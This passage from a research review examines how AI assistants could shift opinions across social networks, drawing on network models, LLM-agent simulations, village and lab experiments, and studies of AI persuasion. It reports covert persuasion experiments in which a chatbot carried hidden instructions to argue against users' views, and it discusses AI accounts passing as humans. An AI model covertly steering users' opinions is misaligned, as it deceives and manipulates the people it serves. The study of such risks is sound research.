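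Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on those of Google's Gemma 3 12B. On abortion, average opinion started out opposed and would have stayed so without the AI, but it became more favourable as more users adopted the tool. When 60 per cent used it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of edits. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

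The AI edits posts from the first step in all these runs. But the linear version has only one equilibrium, and opinions converge to it from any starting point, so an AI switched on after opinions had settled would lead people to the same final opinions as one active from the start.

This depends on people staying anchored to the opinion they first had. If years of living with A change that anchor, starting late matters again. For example, if the average anchor has moved from 0.4 to 0.1 by the time the AI arrives, the final average with λ = 0.1 is 0.43 instead of 0.59, and A keeps its lead.

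A company can change an AI feature's leaning at any time, perhaps with one line of instructions. The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses Grok, xAI's language model. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from its published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, which yielded 1,170 claims. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it.

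One of the four guidelines in the instructions is to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the differences between the two sides were no longer statistically significant. The audit measured what Grok wrote, not whether readers changed their minds.

### Late hubs against a sycophantic AI

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) comes closest to modelling a hub that starts late, but its AI supports the established view. Ordinary people in the model conform to their friends and also have a chatbot that reinforces what they already believe. Under these conditions, a false belief can persist indefinitely. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), studied a single user and found that sycophantic feedback above a critical level strengthens the user's prior belief.

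The late view comes from "aware" people, or teachers, whom the researchers place at hubs. They start with the same kind of false belief as everyone else, but soon learn better and move steadily towards the truth, ignoring their friends. If H is the average belief of ordinary people, with positive values for the false side, then

dH/dt = h(H) + J × k × ω × (H_A − vt − H).

The term h(H) covers each person's own tendencies and the chatbot's reinforcement. J is the strength of conformity, k is the average number of contacts, and ω is the share of links that lead to teachers. The teachers start at H_A and move at speed v.

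For a while the average stays on the false side. At a critical time this state stops being stable, and the population tips towards the truth. The predicted time agreed well with simulations on random and Barabási–Albert networks unless conformity was very weak. It was less accurate for small-world networks, which are highly clustered, like real social networks.

Ghosh and colleagues then held the product of ω and v constant, as a budget. A few large hubs that changed their minds quickly tipped the population sooner than many that changed slowly. This holds only if the teachers' initial belief is further on the false side than the average belief at which the population tips. Otherwise, according to the equation, having more hubs tips the population sooner.

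The teachers' false start adds H_A/v, the time they take to reach neutral, to the critical time. Their lateness delays the tipping by that amount but never prevents it. This follows from the model's assumption that the teachers' conviction grows without limit, so their pull eventually overcomes any resistance. An assistant that gives much the same answer every time has a limited pull, which might never be enough to overturn a sufficiently stable established view.

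### When language models stand in for people

In simulations made up entirely of language models, a node's position in the network has often mattered less than the model's own leanings. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. Each copy started out for, against or neutral and then read its neighbours' messages. A separate model scored the opinions.

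The copies usually came close to agreement, but not on the opinion that the DeGroot model predicts. That model averages the copies' starting opinions, weighting each by the copy's centrality, a measure of how much influence its position in the network gives it. It predicted the right category of final opinion (for, neutral or against) 32 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Yazici and colleagues ran 150 simulations in which a large majority of the copies of an AI model started on one side of a question about bitcoin or veganism. The outcome depended partly on the subject. Copies that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while those that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the copies leaned in favour. The network still affected how quickly the copies agreed, and that speed closely matched classical theory.

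A small bias shared by all the agents is enough to explain this. Suppose that in each round every agent moves to the average of its neighbours' opinions and then 5 per cent of the way towards a fixed opinion set by the model's bias. After 80 rounds, the starting opinions account for less than 2 per cent (0.95 to the power 80) of the result. A hub's centrality affects only how much of that 2 per cent comes from the hub's own starting opinion. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also adds a bias term that doesn't depend on the starting opinions.

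This weakens predictions about a hub that starts with B and then updates like everyone else. An assistant that favours B in every round differs from such a hub because it keeps pulling people towards B. If it pulled everyone 5 per cent of the way towards B each round while their shared leaning pulled them equally hard towards A, they would settle about halfway between the two, whatever their starting opinions.

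Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a stronger conclusion with eight models of up to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar measured how each model revised a stated probability after hearing from a peer, then used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents on three types of network, including Barabási–Albert networks. Connectivity and average degree explained essentially none of the variation in the final average. In the populations simulated from four of the models, agents came to believe known falsehoods.

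When a tenth of the agents were permanently committed to the truth, the final average moved by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The committed agents often prevented agreement instead of winning the others over. Dhayalkar varied how many agents were committed but not whether they were hubs, so the simulations can't establish the hub advantage claimed in the paper's title.

More recent models can also drift. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), groups with an average starting opinion of 0.50 settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The drift occurred because the models misread one another's messages, not because they held an opinion on the subject. When the errors all went in one direction, they accumulated.

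*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) finds that the mix of models affects the level of consensus more than the network or the agents' assigned roles do. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), groups of models from the same family had to agree on a label, and in all seven families they settled most often on the most capable model's label. In this report's terms, a more capable model seems to have a higher influence weight, though even the models whose labels won changed their choices along the way.

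In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) found that structure did matter. They grew networks of 100 agents by preferential attachment and varied how strongly agents linked to others who shared their opinion. The agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts are replaced. In one set of runs, 90 agents strongly disagreed and 10 strongly agreed.

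When links ran only between the two camps, the population of Llama 3.2 3B agents moved to the minority's side. With more links inside each camp, it mostly stayed on the majority's side. If all links run between 90 agents and 10, minority members have on average nine times as many contacts as majority members, so the first arrangement resembles a view that starts late among highly connected agents. But Gemma 3 4B agents hardly moved on the same network, and followed the minority only when the researchers also told them what their neighbours thought.

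Llama's tendency to accept positive statements also contributed to the hubs' success. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) points to a similar dependence on content. It placed a 20 per cent minority at random in ten networks. The majority won every run on every network within about five rounds when the minority said yes, but some networks never reached consensus when the minority said no.

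All these minorities were present from the first round, so they were late only in the sense that the rival view already had more holders. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead added committed agents to a group that had already settled. In their experiments, 50 copies of a model chose between two opinions, one copy at a time, after seeing what all the others had chosen. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

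P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

In this formula, m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. β measures conformity and h measures the model's own leaning. If β is large and h is small, either opinion can persist once it is established, even against the model's leaning. This was true of more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B.

A view introduced late can win permanently. When 35 committed agents joined 50 regular ones in a dispute over gender self-identification, they reversed the majority, and the new majority lasted after they left. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

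Everyone in the experiment saw everyone else, so there were no hubs, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the influence an assistant would need. With β = 2 and no leaning, the population abandons the established view once committed agents equal about 19 per cent of the number of regular agents. For someone who sees 20 contacts, an assistant with an influence weight of about 4 would have the same effect. The *Bayesian Belief Layer* simulations showed no such tipping point as the committed share rose from 5 to 40 per cent, probably because their agents averaged opinions on a scale instead of choosing between two opinions.

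These results don't show that people's starting positions matter little. Copies of one model share the same leaning, so nothing cancels it out, whereas people's leanings differ and partly offset one another. People also remember past arguments and have reputations to protect, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents kept no memory from one choice to the next. Centrality may still be a poor guide to the outcome among people whenever something keeps pulling everyone in the same direction, which could be evidence, a common interest, news coverage or an assistant that most of them consult.

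## Experiments with people in networks

Researchers have used two main kinds of experiment to study how people come to agree. In laboratories and online, they pay participants to settle on a common choice. In villages and schools, they give a message to a few selected people and measure how far it spreads. Only one experiment of either kind introduces a rival view after a group has agreed.

### A well-connected minority against a majority

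In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) gave each of 36 students control of one node in a network. Each player chose red or blue and could switch at any time. The screen showed the current colours of the player's direct contacts and how many further contacts each of them had. If all 36 players had the same colour within a minute, everyone earned money; otherwise nobody did. Some players earned more if the group settled on red and others if it settled on blue, typically $1.25 against $0.75. The students played 81 of these games in one session and changed positions each time.

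Twenty-seven games used networks grown by preferential attachment, in which the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected players preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The players agreed unanimously in 24 of these games, always on the well-connected minority's colour. The majority's colour always took an early lead, because most players began with the colour that paid them more.

Under plain copying, the minority should have lost about half of the games instead of winning them all. Its chance of winning each game would have equalled its share of all link ends. By the growth formula for these networks, that share is about 41 per cent for the 6 best-connected of 36 players, half for the top 9 and 62 per cent for the top 14.

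The players' comments suggest why it did better. In a survey after the session, 27 of the 36 mentioned following contacts who had many connections, being more stubborn when they had many connections themselves, or both. So the hubs probably had an influence weight above 1 and switched less readily than other players, and each of these raises a hub's chances under copying. Following the hubs made sense in this game because their colour was a good clue to which colour would win, whereas someone making up their mind about abortion earns nothing by backing the likely winner.

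In the other 54 games, two groups of 18 preferred different colours. They reached unanimity in 20 of 27 games on preferential-attachment networks but only 11 of 27 on random ones, so hubs seem to help people agree. In some of the 81 games, one side was paid $1.50 for its preferred colour and $0.50 for the other colour, while the opposing side was paid $1.25 and $0.75. The side with more to gain won agreement on its colour in 18 of the 22 such games that ended in unanimity.

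Both colours were available from the start, so the minority's colour was behind but had not started late. It also overcame a lead that had lasted less than a minute.

### A minority that arrives after everyone has agreed

Centola, Becker and colleagues came much closer to testing the effect of a view that is introduced late in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, asked each to type a name for it, and then showed them what their partner had typed. Each group saw the same face in every round, and soon nearly everyone in the group was using the same name.

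When no more than two people were deviating from this convention, confederates of the researchers began typing a different name and kept typing it throughout. They made up 15 to 35 per cent of each group. Participants did not know about the confederates and could not tell who their partner was in any round.

Two partners who typed the same name earned 10 cents each, and two who typed different names lost 10 cents each, although nobody's total could fall below zero. If a quarter of the group are confederates using the new name and everyone else still uses the established one, a participant who sticks with the established name gains about 5 cents a round on average, while one who switches loses about 5 cents. Switching earns more than sticking only when more than half of a person's partners use the new name.

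Even so, the new name won over most participants in all five groups where confederates made up at least 25 per cent. It failed in the five groups with smaller minorities, where on average only 6 per cent of participants were using it at the end. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group. In two groups of the same size, the minority that succeeded had one more member than the one that failed.

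Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people type the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so pairings. When a quarter of partners use the new name, about 1.4 per cent of participants will, at any given moment, have met it by chance in at least 7 of their last 12 pairings. When a fifth use it, only 0.4 per cent will have. These participants then start using the new name, which makes everyone else more likely to meet it. In simulations of large populations, this process becomes self-sustaining when the committed minority exceeds about 24 per cent.

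A critical mass of 25 per cent is well above the roughly 10 per cent needed in the standard naming game, where two mentions in a row can convert someone. Centola and colleagues do not expect their figure to hold everywhere. It depends on how far back people remember, and ten groups are too few to estimate it precisely, even for this game.

An assistant would need an influence weight of about 6.7 to supply a quarter of what a person with 20 human contacts hears on a subject. It would probably need more in practice, because the confederates had two advantages. Participants earned money whenever they matched a confederate, whereas an assistant's users lose nothing by disagreeing with it. Partners were also anonymous, so half a dozen confederates repeating one name could look like a broad change of mind in the group. AI accounts that pass as ordinary people on social media would have this second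 advantage, but an assistant whose users know they are hearing from a single source would not.

### Choosing whom to tell first

Field experiments involve people who know one another and have real decisions to make, but no committed opposition. Most compare well-placed seeds with randomly chosen ones.

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked people in Indian villages who would be good at spreading news. They then told three to five households in each of 213 villages about a free phone number that gave every caller either cash or a mobile phone. The households belonged to nominated "gossips" in a third of the villages and to respected elders in another third, and were chosen at random in the rest. Villages where gossips were told made 11.7 calls on average, compared with 8.1 for random households and 6.9 for elders.

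Choosing the right seeds increased calls by 44 per cent, but from a very low level. In a community of about a thousand people, 11.7 calls is a response rate of roughly 1 per cent. The gossips' position in the network did not appear to explain the whole gain, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers may also have picked people who were talkative or whom others listened to. The researchers deliberately chose a message that people could act on without trusting the messenger.

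Banerjee and colleagues ran a second trial in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, using news of monthly vaccination camps. *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, reports that 27 per cent more children attended the camps when gossips, who are good at passing on news, had received it than when random villagers had. Giving the news to villagers whom others had named as trustworthy brought no clear improvement.

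*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) tested hubs more directly. In 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants, the researchers introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 5 per cent of the people. Depending on the village, these seeds were random people, the people named most often as contacts, or friends named by random people. Such friends tend to be well connected, because someone with many friends is more likely to be named. Each seed received four tickets to give to people outside their household, who could exchange each ticket in a shop for the product and four more tickets.

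The best-connected seeds were named by 2.2 times as many people as random seeds, but villagers redeemed only 61 per cent of the vitamin tickets in their villages, compared with 66 per cent under random seeding. Redemption was highest, at 74 per cent, when the seeds were named friends. For chlorine, it was about 55 per cent under all three methods. Kim and colleagues suggest that the most popular people tend to know one another, so their efforts may have overlapped and missed the edges of the village.

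Another possible reason is that each person chosen received four tickets, whether they had 5 friends or 30, so well-connected people could not make full use of their contacts. The trial shows that popular people were no better at getting four friends to act, but it did not test whether reaching more people helps. It also had only nine villages for each method and product. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, named friends still did better than random people in the first round of vitamin tickets, but there was no clear difference in the second.

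Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, repeated the comparison between named friends and random people on a much larger scale, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and the treatment of childhood illness. The share of households they visited in each village ranged from none to all. Airoldi and Christakis then measured everyone's knowledge, attitudes and practices on 117 measures, including those of people in households that received no visits.

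Choosing named friends achieved the same result with fewer households for 34 of the 117 outcomes, with an average reduction of 7.4 percentage points. When Airoldi and Christakis accounted for which households had received most of their visits, the method was better for 93 outcomes, but the average reduction fell to 2.9 points. Among households that the programme had not selected, where any benefit had to come through other people, the reduction was about 1.5 points. It was larger in villages where the health workers visited few households.

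| Trial | What spread | Seeds | Result compared with random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | News of a prize | Nominated gossips | 44% more calls |
| Banerjee and colleagues | News of a prize | Elders | 15% fewer calls |
| Banerjee and colleagues | News of vaccination camps | Nominated gossips | 27% more children attending |
| Kim and colleagues | Multivitamins | Named friends | 12% more tickets redeemed |
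| Kim and colleagues | Multivitamins | Best-connected people | 8% fewer tickets redeemed |
| Kim and colleagues | Water chlorination | Either of these | No clear difference |
| Airoldi and Christakis | Health knowledge, attitudes and practices | Named friends | Same result with 3 to 7 percentage points fewer households |

Airoldi and Christakis conclude that careful seeding helps knowledge to spread more than it helps practices, but the difference is slight. Named friends had a discernible advantage for 20 of 68 kinds of knowledge and 13 of 44 practices, about 30 per cent of each. Ease of change was a better predictor than the type of outcome. The advantage tended to be larger for outcomes that the visits could readily improve, especially among practices (a correlation of 0.44). Only five of the 117 outcomes were attitudes, the category closest to political or moral opinion, and named friends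 had a discernible advantage for one of them.

The field trial closest to a change of social norm took place in 56 American schools with 24,191 students. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, in *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), mapped who spent time with whom, then encouraged random groups of 20 to 32 students in some of the schools to take a public stand against conflict. Those schools had about 25 per cent fewer official reports of conflict than the others. Paluck and colleagues lowered this figure from 30 per cent in a 2018 correction, where they note that the overall effect is not statistically significant.

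*Changing climates of conflict* reports that the effect was stronger when a group happened to include more "social referents", students who attract a lot of attention from others. These students spread the impression that conflict was less normal than people had thought. This is some evidence that well-connected people can weaken an existing norm. But the students acted in public, where classmates could see who had changed sides, and an assistant's private answers don't show people that.

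### People and AI agents in the same network

Researchers mixed people with software agents in networks before language models became common. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people and placed them in 230 networks of 20. Each player had to choose a colour different from those of all their direct contacts. Players received $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank the longer the group took to resolve every clash.

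In many of the networks, three simple bots joined the players. A bot normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes with its contacts, but in some versions it picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Bots with a little randomness, placed in central positions, shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent. Groups can get stuck when every player is making the best choice given their contacts' colours, and an occasional random move by a bot can help them get unstuck. The bots also changed how people not connected to them played.

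The experiment shows that a few well-placed bots can help a whole group of people solve a shared problem. It is not evidence that a central agent can make its own view win, because the bots had no colour to promote and the players wanted to differ from their contacts, not agree with them.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a language model and the factual question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They arranged 25 written statements in a 5×5 grid, 14 answering yes and 11 answering no. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position, read the latest statements from that position and its neighbours, and chose the one the group "would most likely agree with". The participant then rewrote it to reflect the group's likely view.

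One network consisted of 200 people who took part one after another. Another had equal numbers of people and agents running xAI's Grok-4-Fast, and participants did not know which statements came from the AI. Gaubert and colleagues also ran 21 networks of only Grok agents with the same instructions. They scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation by the variance of the scores, which was about 0.99 at the start.

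| Network | Final polarisation | Correlation between a position and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| People only (one run) | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only (average of 21 runs) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| People and AI (one run) | 0.20 | 0.61 |

In the mixed network, the statements answering no disappeared, leaving only yes and neutral ones, so the side that started slightly ahead won. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the AI agents may have mediated between the two sides, but they call their results preliminary. The uncertainty they report for the AI-only average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs. That is more than the 0.25 gap between the mixed network and the human one, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

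The experiment also did not test a hub or a late start. The AI agents occupied ordinary positions on the grid from the first round, with at most four neighbours each. Every participant left after one turn, so nobody had to give up a view they had defended earlier.

### How people's behaviour compares with the rules

People in these experiments don't all follow the same rule. Kearns and colleagues partly reproduced their games with simulated players who chose each colour with a probability proportional to its share among their contacts multiplied by what it paid them. When both colours pay the same, this is the copying rule. If Mara again has three contacts for A and two for B, but B pays her $1.25 and A $0.75, she chooses B with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 2.25), or 53 per cent, instead of 40. The times that simulated and real players took to agree had a correlation of 0.60. This supports the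 rule as an account of how fast people agree, but it needs an addition, such as more weight for hubs, to explain why the minority always won.

Centola and colleagues' participants behaved more as if they were applying a majority rule to their recent encounters. That rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of their choices. Many of those choices were easy to predict, though, because in the groups where the minority failed, predicting that everyone would keep the established name would also have been right most of the time.

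The results from Honduras fit neither rule alone. Practices changed less readily than knowledge, but they benefited more when health workers visited a larger share of the village. We would expect the second result under a threshold rule, since people who need several examples before acting are more likely to find them when many neighbours have had visits. However, Airoldi and Christakis did not design the trial to test this.

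None of the experiments varied how long people had held a view before a rival appeared, so they don't show directly whether resistance grows with time. Centola and colleagues' rule implies that it grows only until people's memories are full. If people go by their last 12 encounters, a convention that has lasted 12 rounds is as hard to overturn as one that has lasted a thousand. With a memory of 100 encounters, the minority needed to overturn a convention in their simulations rises to about 40 per cent. Their estimate of roughly 12 comes from a game in which older rounds were little use to players, and people may draw on a whole lifetime of encounters on moral questions.

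People can also be attached to a view for its own sake. Centola and colleagues simulated a bias towards the established name and found that it only slightly increased the size of the minority needed. But they did not measure this bias in their participants, who had little reason to care what a stranger's face was called. The chlorine trial offers a hint that old habits are harder to change. Villagers had long used chlorine mainly for washing clothes, and none of the methods for choosing seeds affected how many began using it for drinking water. But purifying water also takes several steps, so the obstacle may have been the task rather than the habit.

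Paying people to agree probably affects the results of the laboratory games more than anything else. It gives them a reason to choose the view they expect others to choose rather than the one they think is better. This protects an established view as long as everyone expects it to last, because a lone dissenter loses money. Once people expect the rival view to win, the same payment makes them switch to it quickly. Some of Kearns and colleagues' groups stayed nearly unanimous on one colour for most of the minute, then switched to the other within seconds.

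None of the researchers in these studies compared paid with unpaid agreement among people. Gaubert and colleagues made a related comparison using only AI agents. Final polarisation averaged 0.36 when the agents had to reflect the group's likely consensus and 0.57 when they gave their own opinion.

Outside the laboratory, the reward for agreeing is often the approval of friends. An assistant cannot offer that, but a widely used one could affect what its users expect other people to think. When people mainly want to fit in, changing those expectations could help a late view more than any argument for it. When people have their own reasons for holding A, the assistant would have to persuade them, and none of these experiments measured how well it could do that.

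## Experiments on how far AI conversations change opinions

One conversation in which an AI openly argues for a view often shifts people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, but most of that effect fades within months. The same argument barely moves people when the AI works it into everyday use. An assistant's influence on a network therefore depends heavily on whether its users encounter the late view in open argument or during everyday use.

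### Covert and open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, directly compared hidden persuasion during ordinary chatbot use with a single, openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot with most of the features of commercial assistants and recruited registered voters in three American states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified version. At the end, the 632 people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view,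 while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 (about half a point). Velez and colleagues also treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as hypothetical votes, which covert argument shifted by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for covert argument's effect on these votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero.

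Part of the gap arose because 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that fits easily into talk about jobs and money and had paid people to use the chatbot. After five weeks they also added news stories and suggested questions to create more openings. Adjusting for people who never encountered the argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

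Much of the rest is probably because the covert arguments were short and their effect faded. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the adjusted estimate was 0.14 standard deviations. These people differ from the others in what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. More exposure did not clearly increase the effect. The third of participants with the most predicted openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

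An assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up a subject if users ask about it themselves. Velez and colleagues came closer to this case in a pilot test on the same platform, where they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income.

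In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to hold the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch likewise note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure". In ordinary use, exposure can be rare. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only 0.04 per cent of conversations concerned abortion and 0.3 per cent concerned immigration.

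### How an AI compares with a human persuader

Nobody has directly measured an assistant's influence weight w, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough guide. It reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured each effect against a chat with an AI about a neutral subject.

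| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Many of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

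If we treat the last column as an estimate of w, an assistant has as much influence as one to three people. In the earlier example with an adoption threshold of 0.2, a weight of 2 sometimes tipped the outcome. That weight is well below the 6.7 an assistant would need to supply a quarter of what someone with 20 contacts hears. Under the majority rule, an assistant with a weight of 2 could convert only people whose contacts were almost evenly divided.

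The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The human persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. But few friends spend 14 minutes making a case for a policy. The experiments also measured how far opinions moved after people heard one persuader, whereas w describes how people weigh several sources that disagree.

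The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Several of the same researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that supplying information was the most effective persuasion strategy, based on experiments with almost 77,000 people.

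In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) reached a similar conclusion by removing one element at a time from conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that argued with evidence lowered people's belief in the theories by 10.9 points out of 100. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8 points.

Conversation may add little to the persuasive effect of a written message. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full dialogue. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that interaction or personal targeting was much more persuasive than one generic message. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots were about as effective as static text and as people with a financial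 incentive to persuade. An established view supported by good articles and leaflets may therefore be less vulnerable to an assistant than the comparison with human persuaders implies.

AI persuasion can also change what people do. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. A signature can be public, so it can contribute more to a cascade than a private change of mind.

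### An average shift and a change of side

Most of the network models require as an input how many people switch from A to B, but most experiments report an average change on a scale. The same average change can correspond to very different numbers of switches. For example, a ten-point drop in everyone's support for A on a 100-point scale would switch everyone to B if they all started at 55, but no one if they all started at 85.

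Participants in the conspiracy experiments began with an average belief of about 81, and the standard dialogue lowered it by 11 points in one experiment and 15 in the other. Of those who began above the midpoint, 16.5 and 23 per cent respectively ended below it, so roughly four in five still thought the theory more likely true than false. In the second experiment, 1.5 per cent of people who had discussed an unrelated subject crossed the midpoint.

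Hackenburg and colleagues found that a much larger share of people switched sides, although the average shift was similar in size. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. More people probably started near the midpoint because the policies were ordinary political proposals. Some people might also have given a different answer if the researchers had simply asked them twice.

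The 21 points in the basic-income experiment are closer to a count of people who switch, but Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the payment. Most participants began as supporters, who therefore only had to become neutral to count as persuaded, while opponents had to become supporters.

### Do firmly held views move less?

In a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved candidate ratings by ten points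 on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics found shifts of 10 to 14 points.

Americans had probably formed firmer views of Trump and Harris than of psychedelics, so this pattern suggests that settled opinions move less, though the experiments also differed in country and subject. Even the smallest of these effects is large for a political campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

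AI conversations can weaken even strongly held beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the evidence-based dialogues lowered belief by 8 points among people who called their theory very important to their understanding of the world. In the second experiment, people who had already heard many counterarguments moved about as far as those who had not.

That experiment also tested something close to the majority rule. Before the dialogue, participants reported how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the AI still lowered belief by 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. The researchers found no reliable trend in the AI's effect across the full range of agreement. Under the majority rule, people whose friends nearly all agree with them would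 not change their opinion, but a fall of 7 points would still leave most of these participants on the same side.

An assistant can also reduce people's confidence in A without persuading them of B. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views but never increased it. In the models with inertia, this loss of confidence would make people more willing to switch when a friend later argued for B.

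All these measures concern how strongly a person holds a view or how familiar the dispute is. None of the experiments compares views a society settled recently with views it settled long ago.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

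Shorter follow-ups show when some of this loss occurs. In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 within three weeks, and to 0.03 about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction. Other effects lasted better over similar periods. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that the loss of confidence persisted for up to 21 days, and Walter still found reduced polarisation after a month.

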